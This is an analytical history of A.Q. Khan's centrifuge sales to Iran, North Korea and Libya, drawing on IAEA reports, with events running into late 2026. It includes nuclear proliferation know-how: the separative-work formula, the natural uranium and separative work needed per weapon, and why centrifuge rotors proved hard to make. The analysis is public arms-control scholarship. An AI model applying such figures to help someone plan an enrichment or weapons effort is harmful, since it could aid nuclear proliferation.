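Iran first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge in 1999, and by 2002 had done so with up to 19 machines. In 2001 it started building two plants at Natanz in central Iran, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and an underground production plant for more than 50,000. Natanz became public knowledge in 2002. The IAEA began asking about it that August, and Iran acknowledged both plants in February 2003.

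Iranian officials first told the inspectors that the programme began in 1997, that it was based on published information and computer simulation, and that no machine had ever held uranium. The agency's enrichment experts did not believe such work could have produced what they saw at Natanz. Iran then refused to let inspectors take samples at Kalaye Electric, removed the equipment and renovated the building. In August 2003 it admitted buying the drawings, and in October it admitted the tests with uranium.

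Work at Natanz went on during the dispute. Iran put gas into a single machine at the pilot plant on 25 June 2003 and first tested a ten-machine cascade there on 19 August, according to the Arms Control Association. A cascade of 164 machines was nearly ready in October, but Iran shut it down in November as part of a voluntary suspension of enrichment, which it was still observing two years later. By February 2007 Iran was feeding gas into cascades in the production plant, and on 3 November that year inspectors confirmed that 18 cascades, about 2,950 machines, had received uranium. The cascades were running below the rate expected of such a plant. Iran claimed to have reached 4.8% uranium-235, but the highest level in the inspectors' samples was 4.0%.

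| Milestone | Date | Years after the 1987 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium gas in a single centrifuge | 1999 | 12 |
| Gas in up to 19 machines at Kalaye Electric | 2002 | 15 |
| A 164-machine cascade nearly ready at Natanz | October 2003 | 16 |
| Eighteen cascades fed at the production plant | November 2007 | 20 |

If a working cascade means a full-sized one in sustained use, Iran first had one between the end of 2005 and early 2007, 18 to 20 years after the first sale. By contrast, Khan's laboratory enriched its first uranium less than two and a half years after he left the Netherlands with the drawings.

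### How much of the delay was technical

Perhaps eight of the twenty years were mainly Iran's choice. It was keeping an option open when it assigned three people to the project for six years, and the suspension added at least two more. Iran accepted the suspension because Natanz had been exposed, so discovery did slow the programme, though only fifteen years after the purchase.

It is harder to tell how much of the delay from 1993 to 1999 was technical. Iran's engineers clearly had technical trouble, since their questions to the network show what they could not do, but the project was also still short of people. After 1999 progress was fairly quick, and Iran went from one machine to a nearly complete cascade in about four years.

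This division depends on Iran's description of its early staffing, and Iran had an interest in making the programme look small. The IAEA said only that the account was "not inconsistent" with its own findings. The staff may also have been small because Iran had few centrifuge engineers, not because it chose to employ so few. When inspectors asked why it had not used the P-2 drawings for years, Iran blamed a shortage of professional staff and said that its managers had given priority to fixing the P-1.

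### Did Khan save Iran any time?

The usual view is that Khan saved Iran years. He supplied a design that had already enriched uranium in Pakistan, with specifications for making the parts and diagrams for connecting the machines. An early American study supports the general point that foreign help saves time. In it, Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need experienced foreign help to do so quickly. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* cites Iran as a case of what the study foresaw.

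*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance or export-controlled materials. In a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense*, edited by Henry Sokolski, Kemp reports that 17 of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges started with small, simple machines, and 14 developed these to a level suitable for weapons without foreign help. Groups of 10 to 20 engineers have built prototypes in one or two years. Much of the necessary information has been public since about 1960, when the United States released reports by Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner of war.

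Kemp thinks Khan may even have held his customers back. The design he stole was advanced and hard to make, and his information lacked key manufacturing specifications. Pakistan's engineers made so many compromises that their centrifuge performed worse than the ones most countries developed themselves. Khan then sold the same troublesome design to Iran. Kemp finds that foreign help sped up the development of a useful centrifuge capability in only two countries, South Africa and Iraq. In both, the help came from experienced German engineers, not Khan. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise found that weapons design documents saved copyists less work than they had hoped.

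Rough arithmetic supports Kemp. Iran's three researchers put in about 20 person-years from 1987 to 1993, and the prototype teams he cites needed 10 to 40. Iran spent about as much labour as a simple centrifuge would have taken and still had no reliable machine. The P-1 may have been the wrong machine to start with, but three people may also have been too few to cover the skills any centrifuge requires.

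Kemp's count of 14 out of 20 is less helpful for judging what Iran could have done alone. It covers only countries that succeeded, so it does not measure how often attempts fail, and it includes Germany, Japan, Sweden and others with far more industry than Iran had in 1987. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that a state must still know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not. That is a large exception, because the governments that buy from smugglers may often be the ones that lack this ability.

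In 2003 the IAEA's experts ruled out that Iran had built Natanz from published sources, simulation and mechanical tests alone. That does not settle Kemp's claim, which is about simpler designs than the Khan design used at Natanz. Iran had also spent only two years studying the literature before it turned to Khan's network, so nobody knows how far it would have got without that help.

There is little sign, then, that the sales saved Iran much time, at least in the first decade. They did determine which centrifuge it built, the P-1, and Iran later installed thousands of them at Natanz. The sales may also have made the project easier to fund, since parts are easier to show a minister than a theory is. Kemp allows that black-market help may have won such programmes more money and political support.

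### Iran's own machines

Iran says that it left the P-2 drawings alone until 2002, when the Atomic Energy Organization hired a private contractor to develop the machine. He decided that Iran could not make the P-2's rotor of maraging steel cylinders joined by bellows, so he designed a shorter one of carbon fibre composite that needed no bellows. He made seven of these rotors and tested them without uranium. The IAEA doubted that he could have done this so soon after first seeing the drawings, and suspected earlier work that Iran had not declared. By 2007 it had found no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 machines or parts before 2002.

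The Institute for Science and International Security (2008), the research group led by Albright, reported that Iran had turned the P-2 into a new model, the IR-2, with a single carbon fibre rotor. Carbon fibre can spin much faster than maraging steel, so the IR-2 matched the P-2's output despite being shorter, and it was cheaper to make. Iran's engineers had removed the need for the part they could not make, which engineers at Kahuta had not managed to do with the P-1. Jones's *Earliest Date Possible for Iran's First Bomb* reports that by February 2012 Iran had installed 164 of an improved version, the IR-2m, and 66 of another model, the IR-4, at the Natanz pilot plant, although neither group was yet producing enriched uranium.

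Iran still needed to import magnets, aluminium and maraging steel, though the contractor could find most raw materials at home. He bought some magnets abroad, but suppliers cancelled his orders for tens of thousands more. Iranian workshops, most of them owned by military industries, were already making the centrifuge components. The exposure of Khan's network in 2003 and 2004 could therefore do little to stop Iran, which had already got what it needed from the network. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* notes that better centrifuges allow a hidden plant to be smaller, which makes secrecy easier.

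### After the strikes of June 2025

By June 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the 3.67% limit in a 2015 agreement that had since collapsed. Going from 60% to weapons grade, about 90%, takes very little further work. For every thousand atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 992 heavier atoms to reach 90%, and it has already removed 988 of them by 60%. The IAEA estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign that the United States later joined. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them (Associated Press, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, in Castanet). Iran says its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme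 until 2003.

The strikes damaged the enrichment plants but also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium. Before the war, inspectors visited Iran's facilities almost daily. Afterwards, Iran suspended cooperation. It then allowed visits to some undamaged sites under an agreement reached in Cairo in September 2025, but abandoned that agreement when the United Nations reimposed sanctions. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting subsided in April, but there was still no settlement in November.

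The IAEA said in a report of 13 November 2026 that it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Both figures describe what Iran had before the bombing. Inspectors had reached only the Bushehr power station that autumn, and in September the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Grossi wrote that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. His reason was the lack of access, and the agency did not claim that Iran had moved uranium into a weapons programme. In June he had described a "widespread impression"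 that the 60% stock was still at Isfahan, where Iran had kept it before the war, according to The Times of Israel in *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026), but Iran may have others elsewhere. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to see the next day. According to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, diplomats suspect that the plant is in a tunnel network there, but no inspector has entered the plant, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any uranium.

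## North Korea: enrichment for a state that already had plutonium

North Korea did not need A.Q. Khan to build a bomb. When it received centrifuges from Pakistan, probably in the late 1990s, it already had a reactor and a chemical plant for producing plutonium, the main bomb material besides enriched uranium. It could also offer ballistic missiles, which Pakistan badly wanted.

### Missiles and centrifuges

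Pakistan and North Korea had traded conventional arms since the 1970s. Laufer dates their missile cooperation to 1992, while the Congressional Research Service (2006) thinks it became serious with Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto's visit to Pyongyang in 1993. Khan's laboratory, KRL, worked on missiles as well as centrifuges, and its engineers adapted the No Dong missile into Pakistan's Ghauri with North Korean help. Khan made at least 13 trips to North Korea, accompanied by military staff from KRL. The missile trade gave him contacts there and provided a non-nuclear explanation for the flights to anyone who noticed them.

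In 1996 Pakistan ran short of foreign currency, and visits between Pakistan and North Korea became more frequent. The usual suspicion is that Pakistan began trading enrichment technology for missile technology, but Laufer notes that outsiders don't know whether the visitors discussed anything besides missiles. In the summer of 2001 American satellites spotted missile components being loaded into a Pakistani cargo plane near Pyongyang. Intelligence services assumed that Pakistan was providing nuclear technology in return, again without hard evidence.

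The United States imposed sanctions on KRL in the spring of 2003 for the missile trade alone. The State Department said it had too little evidence to punish nuclear transfers. Washington also needed Pakistan's help against terrorism at the time, and the Congressional Research Service asked whether that need had taken precedence over stopping proliferation. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what American intelligence knew.

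### What Pakistan sent

Both governments at first denied any nuclear transfer. President Musharraf later said that Khan had sent North Korea centrifuges, but the reported numbers vary and all rest on his word. In September 2005 he told the New York Times that Khan had sent "probably a dozen", according to SpaceWar's *Musharraf Khan Supplied Probably A Dozen Centrifuges To Pyongyang* (2005). VOA reported the number from the same interview as "more than a dozen". In his memoir a year later, Musharraf put it at two dozen, as CBS News noted.

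Even two dozen machines would have been too few to make bomb material directly. If they were P-2s, they would have produced roughly 100 to 150 SWU a year and needed at least twenty years to make the 15 kilograms of bomb material for one weapon. American officials told the New York Times that the machines mattered as samples, which North Korean engineers could copy. Laufer writes that Khan may also have supplied drawings, technical data and some depleted uranium hexafluoride. Centrifuges enrich this gas, and the depleted kind, which contains little uranium-235, is good enough for testing a machine.

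North Korean technicians also trained at KRL, according to research by Albright and Paul Brannan. The training may have been worth more than the hardware, since it could have passed on tacit knowledge.

The dates are also uncertain. Laufer puts the first suspected transfers at about 1997. The Pakistani government says they ended in 2001, but Laufer writes that they are believed to have continued until 2003.

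Musharraf maintained that Khan had acted without official help. Khan later said in an interview published by Fox News (2015) that the centrifuges had gone to North Korea with Musharraf's consent. He also claimed that General Jehangir Karamat, an earlier army chief, had known of an exchange of enrichment help for missile technology. According to several reports, Karamat secretly visited Pyongyang in December 1997. Karamat denies that he made the visit or knew of the exchange.

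Khan's own account complicates the idea of a barter. In the same interview he said that after the Kargil conflict with India in 1999, Pakistan tried to return some North Korean missiles to avoid paying for them, and paid only after he intervened. If so, Pakistan bought those missiles with money, though the Ghauri deal was several years older and may have had different terms. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts. Musharraf was protecting the army and himself, and Khan wanted to share the blame. The case for official involvement consists of circumstantial evidence and Khan's word.

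### A second route to the bomb

Plutonium forms when uranium fuel sits in a working reactor. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. Outsiders can monitor this process fairly well, because a reactor gives off a lot of heat and the chemistry leaves traces. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) reports that inspectors used such traces in North Korea during six inspections in 1992 and 1993. They found that the country's plutonium and its waste did not match, which indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

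The dispute led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994, in which North Korea promised the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two modern power reactors. The IAEA monitored the freeze at five facilities and kept inspectors at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, until the end of 2002.

If Khan's deliveries began in about 1997, the centrifuges arrived while those inspectors were in the country. Under the freeze, the inspectors monitored the plutonium facilities, but a centrifuge programme needed none of these, and its plant could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Khan's technology, which was Iran's main route to bomb material, gave North Korea a way around an agreement that had closed the plutonium route.

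### The confrontation of 2002

In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea about enrichment. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Squassoni, 2003), North Korea "reportedly admitted" to a secret programme, and the press reported that Pakistan had traded centrifuge technology for help with missiles. North Korea then denied for years that it had any such programme.

The Agreed Framework collapsed within weeks. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze. It began breaking the IAEA's seals on 21 December, and the inspectors left on the 31st. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a plutonium bomb in October 2006. So after others discovered, or suspected, the secret enrichment route, North Korea reopened the plutonium route that inspectors had been monitoring.

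Whether the Americans were right to force the issue depends partly on how advanced the enrichment programme was in 2002, which is still unknown. In April 2003, German authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal that was carrying strong aluminium tubing to North Korea. According to Laufer, the tubes' specifications suited the outer casings of P-2 centrifuges. The size of the cargo suggests that North Korea was by then trying to build many centrifuges, but it was still buying casings, so it did not yet have a finished plant.

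### Hecker's visit to Yongbyon

On 12 November 2010 North Korea showed its enrichment plant to three visitors from Stanford University, including Siegfried Hecker, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997. On each of his six earlier trips, officials had denied that the country was enriching uranium. Hecker (2010) writes in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* that he expected to see a few small cascades, but from an observation deck he saw two long halls filled with centrifuges.

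The chief process engineer said that the plant had 2,000 machines in six cascades, with a total capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. He denied that they were P-1s and, when pressed, said that the rotors contained iron. Hecker concluded that they were most likely P-2s, whose rotors are usually made of maraging steel. The claimed capacity also fits, because it works out to 4 SWU per machine, about what a P-2 should produce. The engineer said that the plant was making low-enriched fuel for a new power reactor. Hecker calculated that the cascades, if reconfigured, could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for two or three weapons using 15 kilograms each.

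Hecker could not confirm that the machines were running, and his hosts hurried him through the facility. They said North Korea had made every component itself, but gave no concrete answers when he asked about the rotors and bearings.

The IAEA interviewed Hecker afterwards. In its 2011 report, quoted by the Foreign Policy Association, the agency judged the layout and the size of the casings "broadly consistent" with a design spread by a clandestine supply network, by which it meant Khan's. It also had information that North Korea had acquired some of its enrichment technology from that network. Albright and Brannan (2011) point out in *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report* that Khan had given his network a design for a cascade of 344 P-2s. Two thousand machines in six cascades would average about 333 per cascade, which is close to that figure.

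The building's history shows how hard such a plant is to find. It had been a workshop for making reactor fuel, and Hecker had walked through it in February 2008 to check that North Korea had disabled the equipment. IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 and stayed until April 2009. North Korea fitted out the centrifuge halls after they left and, by its own account, finished about nineteen months later, a few days before Hecker returned. The building stood in the middle of a site that foreign analysts had been studying in satellite images for years.

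North Korea could not have gone from nothing to 2,000 centrifuges in nineteen months, so it must have tested machines, and probably small cascades, somewhere else first. The Associated Press inferred that North Korea had either bought the centrifuges before the Khan network was exposed in 2003 and stored them, or found new suppliers. It may also have copied many of them from Khan's samples. Whichever happened, work had gone on for years at sites that inspectors never saw.

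The American government publicly accused North Korea of having an enrichment programme about five years after 1997, but no outsider saw a plant until thirteen years after 1997, on a date North Korea chose. Hecker (2010), writing a month after the visit, was not surprised that the programme existed, but the plant's size and sophistication stunned him. Purchases and intelligence had revealed that a secret programme existed long before outsiders could say where it was or how big it was.

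### North Korean enrichment in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, but it has followed the recent expansion quite closely through satellite images and public information. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports that North Korea began a new building at Yongbyon in December 2024. In June 2025 Grossi told the agency's board that it resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. CSIS, an American research centre, quotes him as saying in March 2026 that the power supply and cooling also matched Kangson's. Outsiders could recognise the plant in satellite images because North Korea was repeating a design they already knew.

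Analysts could infer much less about the new building's output from its outside features. In April 2026 Grossi expected a significant increase in capacity but said it was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, Euronews (2026) reported. On 3 June North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges. Kim said the country's capacity to produce weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. IAEA analysts matched the photographs to the new building, and in a report of 28 August the agency estimated that the building's two floors could hold up to 28 cascades, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026). The agency also saw signs that enrichment had begun in January 2026 in an annex at Kangson, Egypt Independent reported.

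VERTIC, a British research group that studies treaty verification, estimated the combined capacity at 90,900 SWU a year after the new plant opened. *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports VERTIC's calculation that this capacity could yield about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Actual production could be well below that if machines fail or stand idle.

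If the estimate is roughly right, North Korea has more than eleven times the enrichment capacity it claimed in 2010. At 15 kilograms a weapon, 375 kilograms would be enough for 25 weapons a year, whereas Hecker thought in 2010 that the Yongbyon reactor could supply plutonium for about one. Uranium enrichment, which Khan helped North Korea develop, can therefore probably supply far more bomb material than the plutonium production it already had. The reactor is still running, and Davenport cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate that North Korea had about 60 warheads in March 2026.

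Grossi reported in November 2026 that builders had started another extension in mid-September, this time to the original Yongbyon plant, and had finished the outside by late October (*N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, The Korea Times, 2026).

### Why North Korea got so much from so little

North Korea did better than Iran with technology from the same seller. In *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, Albright and Brannan (2011) judged that, if its claims were accurate, North Korea had achieved more than Iran in less time and with the more advanced P-2 centrifuge. By Hecker's figures, Iran had about 4,000 P-1s working in 2010, with a total capacity of about 4,000 SWU a year, while North Korea claimed twice that capacity from half as many machines.

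The most likely reason is that North Korea could already do much of the work itself. In 1992 it had declared uranium mines and plants for concentrating the ore, and it also made its own reactor fuel and separated its own plutonium. As an exporter of ballistic missiles, it also had machinists used to working with strong alloys to fine tolerances. It could even make uranium hexafluoride. The IAEA concluded that North Korea was very likely the source of a large cylinder of the gas that the Khan network delivered to Libya in February 2001. One of Khan's customers had apparently become a supplier to another within about four years, as Braun and Chyba's idea of a proliferation ring would predict.

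Iran is an imperfect comparison because it got poor P-1 parts and, later, P-2 drawings, while North Korea got complete machines and training at KRL. Hecker believes that North Korea had started work on enrichment in the 1970s or 1980s, which would make its progress look faster than it was. Iran also suspended its programme for two years under diplomatic pressure, which North Korea never did.

Libya is a closer match on hardware. Khan sent it 20 complete P-1 centrifuges in 1997 and two P-2s in 2000, about as many machines as Musharraf says went to North Korea. Libya never got a plant to work. The machines were far more useful to North Korea, whose engineers could already build most of the rest of a plant.

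## Libya: a complete purchase that never worked, and how the network was found

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 and opened its sites to the IAEA, so outsiders know more about its purchases than about Iran's or North Korea's. The agency reported its findings chiefly in May 2004, August 2004 and September 2008. It called Libya's two kinds of centrifuge the L-1 and the L-2, but these were in effect Khan's P-1 and P-2. The IAEA's centrifuge experts found that Libya's drawings had much in common with the P-1 and P-2 designs, and with the early European machines on which those designs were based.

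### What Libya ordered and what arrived

When Libya turned down Khan's first offer in 1984, a foreign expert was already helping its technicians develop a centrifuge. They still had no working machine when he left in 1992. Meanwhile, Libyan officials had gone back to Khan, meeting him in late 1989 and again in January 1991, when Libya received some drawings and P-1 components. According to the IAEA's 2008 report, the Libyans thought the information was worth less than they had paid for it. A United Nations embargo stopped the deal in 1992. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, and the network later delivered some of it to Iran.

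Libya left these early dealings with Khan out of the four-page chronology it gave the agency in December 2003. Inspectors learned of them only in early 2007, from members of the network, and Libya then supplied the details. Even a government that had promised full disclosure, and mostly kept its promise, took more than three years to give a reasonably complete account.

In July 1995 Libya decided to revive the programme, and this time it bought on a much larger scale. According to the IAEA, Libya's main purchases were as follows.

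| Item | What Libya sought | What it had received by the end of 2003 | What it did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | Enough for small test cascades | 20 complete machines and most parts for 200 more, from 1997 | Tested single machines and began three cascades |
| P-2 centrifuges | 5,000, later raised to 10,000 | Two complete machines in September 2000 and, from December 2002, large numbers of parts | Left the parts in their boxes |
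| Uranium hexafluoride gas | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes, in September 2000 and February 2001 | Stored it |
| Machine shop for making centrifuge parts | One | One, in late 2001 | Set it up at Janzour, near Tripoli |
| Weapon design and manufacturing documents | Unclear | One set, in late 2001 or early 2002 | Nothing, by its own account |

The price is uncertain. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information on its payments, but the agency's reports do not give a total. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), an essay by Daniel Salisbury for the British defence research institute RUSI, repeats a story from the memoirs of George Tenet, CIA director at the time. The CIA believed that Khan had charged $100 million, but when its officers put this figure to the Libyans, the Libyans replied that they had thought the price was $200 million. Both figures could be right, since one side may have meant the sums already paid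 and the other the full contract. The lower figure is also the top of the range Clary gave in 2004.

### Ten weapons a year on paper

The 10,000 machines would have made a large plant. To see how large, take a plant that turns a quantity F of natural uranium into a quantity P of enriched product and a quantity W of waste. Engineers measure the separative work with a "value function" of the uranium-235 fraction x in each stream:

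V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

Making 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 5,460 kilograms of natural uranium and produces about 5,430 kilograms of waste. The value function is 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed, which gives about 4,800 separative work units (SWU). Ten thousand P-2 centrifuges, at roughly 5 SWU a year each, would supply 50,000 SWU a year, enough for about ten such batches.

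Albright and Hinderstein also estimated that the plant could have supplied enough material for roughly ten weapons a year. That estimate allows 25 kilograms per weapon, a cautious figure close to the IAEA's threshold. A more efficient design would need 15 kilograms, in which case the plant could have supplied enough for about seventeen weapons a year.

But Libya could not have supplied such a plant with enough uranium. Making ten weapons a year would have required about 55 tonnes of natural uranium, or about 80 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride gas. The 20 tonnes of gas that Libya asked for would have lasted about three months, and the 2 tonnes that arrived held at most a quarter of the uranium needed for one weapon.

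Between 1978 and 1981 Libya had imported ore concentrate containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium, enough for nearly 300 weapons, but it had no way to turn the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride gas. In the mid-1980s it had bought a conversion plant in modules from a Japanese company. According to the IAEA's May 2004 report, the plant came without instructions for assembly or operation, and the supplier never delivered the equipment for the last step, making the hexafluoride. Libya kept the modules in storage until 1998 and never processed uranium in them.

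By the end of 2003 Libya had not enriched any uranium and had no centrifuge cascade running. In late 2000 its engineers had begun to install three P-1 cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. They had finished none by April 2002, when the government moved the equipment to another site for security. If all 92 centrifuges had worked, they would have produced around 230 SWU a year and taken about twenty years to make enough material for one weapon.

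Libya had trouble running even a single centrifuge. According to the 2008 report, it completed its first successful test of a P-1 by October 2000, three years after receiving 20 assembled machines. The agency's May 2004 report mentions only two successful high-speed tests, both between May and December 2002. Inspectors also found pieces of crashed rotors.

### Why the purchase failed

Some of the blame belongs to the sellers. The P-2 components that reached Libya included no rotating parts, so nobody could have assembled a centrifuge from them. The rotor is the hardest part to make, because it has to spin extremely fast without breaking or wobbling. Albright and Hinderstein report that the South African firm TradeFin tried to make the P-2's maraging steel rotors and failed. Iran's contractor, working from the same design at about the same time, also decided he could not make them. The network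 had accepted an order for 10,000 machines without a reliable source of their most important component.

Libya may have decided to make the missing parts itself. The network had sold it the machine shop to produce spares and extra centrifuges, and Albright and Hinderstein suggest that the shop might have had to make any component that the foreign workshops could not supply. The network also provided detailed manufacturing instructions for many of the parts. But Libyan machinists, who were new to this work, would have had to do a job that an experienced engineering firm had failed at.

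Foreign experts trained Libyan engineers in power systems, welding, gas handling, quality control, heat treatment and computer-controlled machining, at places in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The network also supplied instructions on compact disks. But Libya told the IAEA that none of the training included practical work on assembling or running a centrifuge.

The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer attributes the failure to the way Libya was governed. Her book *Unclear Physics* (2016) compares the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Libya, drawing on interviews with officials who worked on them. She argues on the website War on the Rocks that personal dictators weaken their own states' institutions to stay in power, which leaves those states unable to plan, carry out and review complicated technical projects. Leaders may hear that a programme is going well when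 nothing in it works. Muammar Gaddafi went further than Saddam Hussein in weakening the state. According to *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary of the book from Stanford University's CISAC, Saddam broke up the Iraqi state apparatus into competing parts, while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions in pursuit of a "stateless state".

In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer describes Libya's programme as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another, mostly because the state was so weak. The IAEA's findings fit this account well. Libya told the agency that it had repeatedly reorganised the bodies in charge of the programme between 1986 and 2003, and had lost many of the records as a result. It also said that it had not checked whether the weapon documents were credible. This surprised the inspectors, who thought the logical step for a country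 spending so much on enrichment was to find out what else a weapon required. They visited institutes, factories and universities and found no sign that Libya was concealing such work.

State weakness explains only part of the failure. The embargo interrupted the 1991 deal, and in 2002 Libya had to dismantle its unfinished cascades to keep the programme secret. The same official ran the programme from 1995 onwards, so its last phase had more continuity than the reorganisations suggest. Some of the Libyan officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed said that it had never been much of a programme. If they were right, weak commitment may also explain part of the failure, though people who have given up a weapons programme have reason to play it down.

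Experts disagree about whether Libya would have succeeded if nobody had stopped it. Albright and Hinderstein thought it could have assembled the plant in four or five years and then produced significant amounts of highly enriched uranium. ElBaradei, who visited Libya in December 2003, told reporters of his "gut feeling" that it was three to seven years from a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer considers success very unlikely. The shorter estimates depend on the continuing technical help that the network had promised. With experienced foreigners to run the plant, Libya's lack of engineers would have mattered less. But the network could not supply the rotors, and a foreign expert had already spent about ten years in Libya without getting one centrifuge to work. Braut-Hegghammer's view therefore seems closer to the truth, at least for periods of five years or less.

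### Early suspicions and missed chances

Khan could have gone to prison before he sold anything. The Dutch authorities already suspected him in 1975, when his employer took him off enrichment work. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in a 2005 radio interview that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan, because it wanted to follow him and learn more. He said the Americans asked again in 1986 for the same reason. This is one politician's recollection of events long past, and it shifts much of the blame from the Dutch government to the American government.

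If Lubbers is right, the two decisions deserve different judgements. In 1975 nobody knew that Khan would become a seller, and the obvious danger was a Pakistani bomb. Arresting him might have delayed that bomb by years, since Pakistan would have lost the drawings, the list of suppliers and the man who knew how to use them. By 1986 the plant at Kahuta could run without him, so his arrest would have done little to slow Pakistan's programme, but it would have come a year before the first known sale to Iran. Farouq and Tahir might have sold something without Khan, but they would have lost the person who controlled Kahuta's surplus machines and designs.

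More evidence of onward sales appeared in the following decade. Albright and Hinderstein write that by the early 1990s Western intelligence agencies suspected Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme. In the late 1980s Khan had also published technical journal articles that showed he was willing to spread sensitive information and may have served as advertisements. The Iraqi memo about his offer came to light in 1995. Albright and Hinderstein blame the United States and its allies for failing to act on such leads, and say that Washington too often put other aims ahead of exposing Khan.

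International inspection did no better in Libya. Libya had been under IAEA safeguards since 1980, but the agency's inspectors were there to check the material and facilities it declared. They missed misconduct even at the Tajura research centre, which they visited. Between 1984 and 1990, Libyan scientists there irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in a Soviet-built reactor and separated a tiny amount of plutonium from two of them. The Los Angeles Times (2004) noted that the IAEA was monitoring the reactor throughout. Business Recorder's *Libya secretly made bomb grade plutonium* (2004) quotes a critic who found it "especially disturbing" that Libya had used inspected facilities without the agency noticing.

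### From penetration to the BBC China

According to Albright and Hinderstein, American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. Salisbury writes that Western services had moles inside it by the autumn of 2003. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who supervised the production of centrifuge parts at SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, has repeatedly been named as a possible source. He later said he had helped end Libya's programme, and press reports have linked him to the CIA.

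SCOPE made about 15% of the components meant for Libya. Its first three shipments got through. The fourth went through Dubai, where workers loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship bound for Tripoli. After passing through the Suez Canal, the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October 2003. According to one account in RUSI's essay, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers, and American military trucks took the containers to a guarded warehouse nearby. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts.

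Although their search drew on sources inside the network, the officials missed one container. It reached Libya in March 2004, three months after the country had renounced its programme, and Libya reported it to the IAEA. Albright and Hinderstein write that the ship was also carrying many centrifuge parts from Turkey that nobody intercepted, which were probably in this container. The intelligence came mainly from the Malaysian end of the operation, which may be why the officials found the Malaysian parts and not the Turkish ones.

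Washington and London kept the seizure quiet at first and used it in negotiations. It cannot have started the talks, because Gaddafi's envoys had approached Britain and the United States in March 2003, about seven months earlier. Salisbury argues that it strengthened the Western negotiators by showing how much they knew and leaving Gaddafi less room for manoeuvre. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya* reports that the Bush administration credited the seizure with contributing to this decision. Martin Indyk, a diplomat under President Clinton, wrote in 2004 that Libya had already offered to give up its weapons of mass destruction in secret talks in 1999, when it wanted an end to sanctions. Gaddafi was probably already inclined to trade the programme away, and the seizure probably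 made it harder for him to keep part of it hidden.

Between late January and early March 2004, American aircraft and ships removed the centrifuges, their parts and related sensitive equipment from Libya. The weapon documents went too, under IAEA seal. Inspectors could now trace the parts to the workshops that had made them. The agency eventually listed equipment and components from entities in thirteen countries, among them Japan, South Korea, Spain and Liechtenstein.

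The Pakistani government had resisted moving against Khan. In September 2003 the IAEA's governing board asked all countries to help explain where Iran's centrifuges came from, a request that everyone understood to be aimed at Pakistan. Colin Powell, then the American secretary of state, later recalled that in early 2004 he told Musharraf that Washington would publish its evidence within a few weeks, and that Musharraf had better deal with the matter first. Khan confessed on television on 4 February.

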